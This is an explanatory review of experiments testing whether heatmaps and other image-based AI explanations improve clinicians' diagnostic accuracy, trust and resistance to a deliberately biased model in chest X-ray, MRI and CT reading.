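To find out what a heatmap adds to an AI's diagnosis, researchers need to compare doctors who see both with doctors who see only the diagnosis. They also need to include some incorrect diagnoses, since many people hope that the map will help doctors notice when the AI is wrong.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants across 13 US states for *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. According to The Hospitalist, 231 saw only the AI's predictions and 226 also saw image-based explanations. Each clinician read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

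The first two cases came without AI and gave a baseline accuracy of 73%. Six cases then came with predictions from either a standard model or one that the researchers had made systematically biased. The last case came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Healthcare Dive gives these changes from the baseline, in percentage points:

| What clinicians saw | Standard model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
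| Prediction alone | +2.9 | −11.3 |
| Prediction with explanation | +4.4 | about −9 |

The advice had the largest effect. The standard model's predictions helped a little, while a biased model's predictions did almost four times as much harm. Adding explanations to the standard model's predictions brought a further 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. The difference between the two groups would have a standard error of about 0.9 points even if all six AI cases had used the standard model and every answer had been independent. The true standard error must be larger because some cases used biased models.

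Explanations recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost with the biased models, and this improvement was not statistically significant. The researchers had hypothesized that "commonly used image-based explanations" would help clinicians partly recover, according to the trial registration reproduced in Veeva's *human algorithm interactions for acute respiratory failure diagnosis*. The result doesn't rule that out, because a symmetric 95% interval around 2.3 that includes zero must reach at least 4.6, about two-fifths of the loss. But there is no good evidence that the explanations protected anyone, and even with a partial recovery, clinicians would have done better with no AI at all.

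This is the most direct test so far of whether doctors will overrule a model when they see a highlight in the wrong place. Its result fits the doubts of Ghassemi and colleagues about using explanations for individual patients. The clinicians were judging whole cases, with symptoms and laboratory results as well as an X-ray, so they may have paid the explanations little attention. The accuracy figures can't show whether they ignored the explanations or misread them.

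### Boxes drawn by hand

Another experiment, run online from April to September 2022, compared highlighted regions with a different kind of explanation. The participants were 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine. Most were still in training. Each read eight chest X-rays with suggestions from a supposed AI tool, six of them right and two wrong.

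Half of the experiment used boxes around the regions that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other half showed a typical X-ray of the suggested disease next to the patient's own, with a statement that the tool had found the two similar. There was no actual AI tool, and radiologists prepared the boxes and chose the example images to imitate a high-performing system. They made the boxes more precise when the stated confidence was higher. The experiment therefore tested idealized highlights rather than the output of Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad.

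| | Boxes on the X-ray | Typical example image |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy, wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time with the advice, right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time with the advice, wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

When the advice was right, physicians were significantly more accurate if they saw boxes. When it was wrong, they did slightly worse with boxes, but the difference of 2.5 points has a standard error of about 4, so the boxes could have done moderate harm or some good. The boxes saved about four seconds per case whether the advice was right or wrong.

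Physicians' accuracy depended far more on whether the advice was correct than on which explanation they saw. Across both kinds of explanation, it was about 89% when the advice was correct and 25% when it was wrong. Overall accuracy was 76% for physicians who saw boxes and 71% for those who saw example images. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 75%.

Boxes also increased what the researchers called "simple trust", whether the advice was right or wrong. This measure divides how closely a physician's diagnosis matched the advice by the time spent considering it, so a doctor who agrees after 10 seconds scores twice as high as one who agrees after 20. Because boxes made people faster, some of the increase may reflect speed rather than a greater willingness to accept bad advice. Quick acceptance of a wrong diagnosis is still worrying, but the accuracy figures don't establish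 that boxes made it more common.

When the advice was right, boxes helped radiologists only if the tool's stated confidence was low, and other physicians only if it was high. The confidence figures were random numbers between 65% and 94%, so the non-radiologists were responding to meaningless information. Physicians did not rate either kind of explanation as significantly more useful, so their opinions would not have revealed the difference in accuracy.

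The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether a box is better than no explanation. It also recorded no diagnoses before the advice appeared, so it can't show how much the advice helped overall. The boxes' advantage over example images may not hold for real heatmaps, because Grad-CAM often missed small lesions on chest X-rays.

### Tests with real SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps

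*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They scored 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The additional improvement from the map was not statistically significant.

The surgeons worked through the three conditions one after another, so some of the small gain with SmoothGrad may have come from practice or from thinking about a scan again. The review covers about 51 experiments and rates this one among the eight with a low risk of bias.

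An overall average also can't show how the maps affected surgeons when the AI's prediction was wrong. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of scans. If the maps raised surgeons' accuracy by 2 points on those scans and lowered it by 10 points on the rest, the average gain would be 0.8 points, the same as in the experiment. There is no sign that this happened, but a small average gain doesn't rule out substantial harm in the cases where surgeons most need protection.

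Results for Grad-CAM look much better in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026). Three radiologists assessed 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read the images about 25% faster.

Much of this improvement may have nothing to do with how well the map explains the network's prediction. The radiologists always read the images unaided first, so when they used the heatmap they were reading familiar scans for a second time. The heatmap also gave them the AI's advice, because a bright spot on a lung shows where the network found something suspicious. They never read the scans with the network's prediction but without the map, so the two accuracy figures cannot separate the effects of the advice, the map and the second look.

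### Ratings from doctors

Doctors often say that explanations increase their trust in an AI system. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (2024) found a significant positive association between explanations and trust in four of seven studies of medical imaging. One of them surveyed pathologists about highlighted regions in tissue images, and 70% agreed that the explanations had raised their trust, while about 10% disagreed.

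In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, though, clinicians needed to trust the standard model more and the biased one less. A general rating of trust can't measure whether they do that.

Developers also ask clinicians to rate how plausible the maps look. In *PulmoX-Net* (2026), clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps from a network that sorts chest X-rays into nine categories. They gave the maps an average of 4.39 out of 5 and judged that 95% corresponded at least partly with the expected abnormality. All 100 maps came from X-rays that the network had classified correctly, so the ratings can't show whether maps for misclassified X-rays would look less plausible. In 9% of the maps, the clinicians saw signs that the network was attending to artefacts, which would be a reason to test it further.

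*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) tested whether doctors trust an AI more when its reasons match their own, using explanations that named features of a skin lesion. Among images on which clinician and AI agreed about the diagnosis, the correlation between trust and shared reasons was 0.087 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.15), so matching reasons accounted for less than 1% of the variation in trust. These explanations were more specific than a heatmap, so the relation could be different for Grad-CAM, where a doctor has to guess which feature inside the highlighted area mattered.

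### The case for keeping heatmaps

The strongest evidence that explanations help comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. One group saw only the AI's output, and the other also saw a heatmap explaining it. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on X-rays with and without lesions, was 79.1% for the first group and 83.8% for the second. Because both groups had the AI's output, the difference of 4.7 points (95% interval 1.1 to 8.3) estimates what the heatmap added.

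Radiologists had the same disease detection rate, 90.4%, with and without heatmaps. The benefit therefore does not seem to have come from drawing a tired reader's eye to a small finding, which is a common argument for heatmaps. If this rate is the share of X-rays with lesions that radiologists caught, the whole benefit came from X-rays without lesions. Radiologists would have correctly cleared about 68% of these without heatmaps and 77% with them. The heatmaps may have helped them dismiss false alarms, perhaps by showing that the AI had reacted to something harmless. In the paper's other experiment, on inspecting manufactured products, heatmaps did affect detection.

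Some radiologists describe the same kind of checking. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) reports interviews with radiologists about several kinds of explanation for an AI that judges how far a cancer has spread. One kind let them check individual lesions and catch local errors, but not errors in how the AI got from the lesions to the cancer's stage. Their confidence in the AI fell when the display exposed a mistake, as it should. It rose when the display matched their own observations, which is helpful only if those observations were right. Interviews can't establish how many errors doctors would catch in practice.

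The evidence is weaker for small findings. Grad-CAM fell furthest short of radiologists on lung lesions, because its outlines were too broad and its brightest point often missed the lesion. In the lung CT study with three radiologists, the maps missed or insufficiently highlighted only about three to five lesions in 912 images. But these were typically nodules under 3 millimetres or faint ones near the edge of the lung, which a reader could easily overlook too. A doctor used to searching where the map is bright might pay less attention to the places where these nodules appear.

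Arun and colleagues' recommendation to train a detector to locate small findings still applies. The physicians who saw hand-drawn boxes did well when the accompanying advice was right, which suggests that accurate localization is useful whether or not it explains a classifier. A detector would not show why a separate classifier reached its diagnosis, so a hospital that needed to audit the classifier would still have a use for the heatmap.
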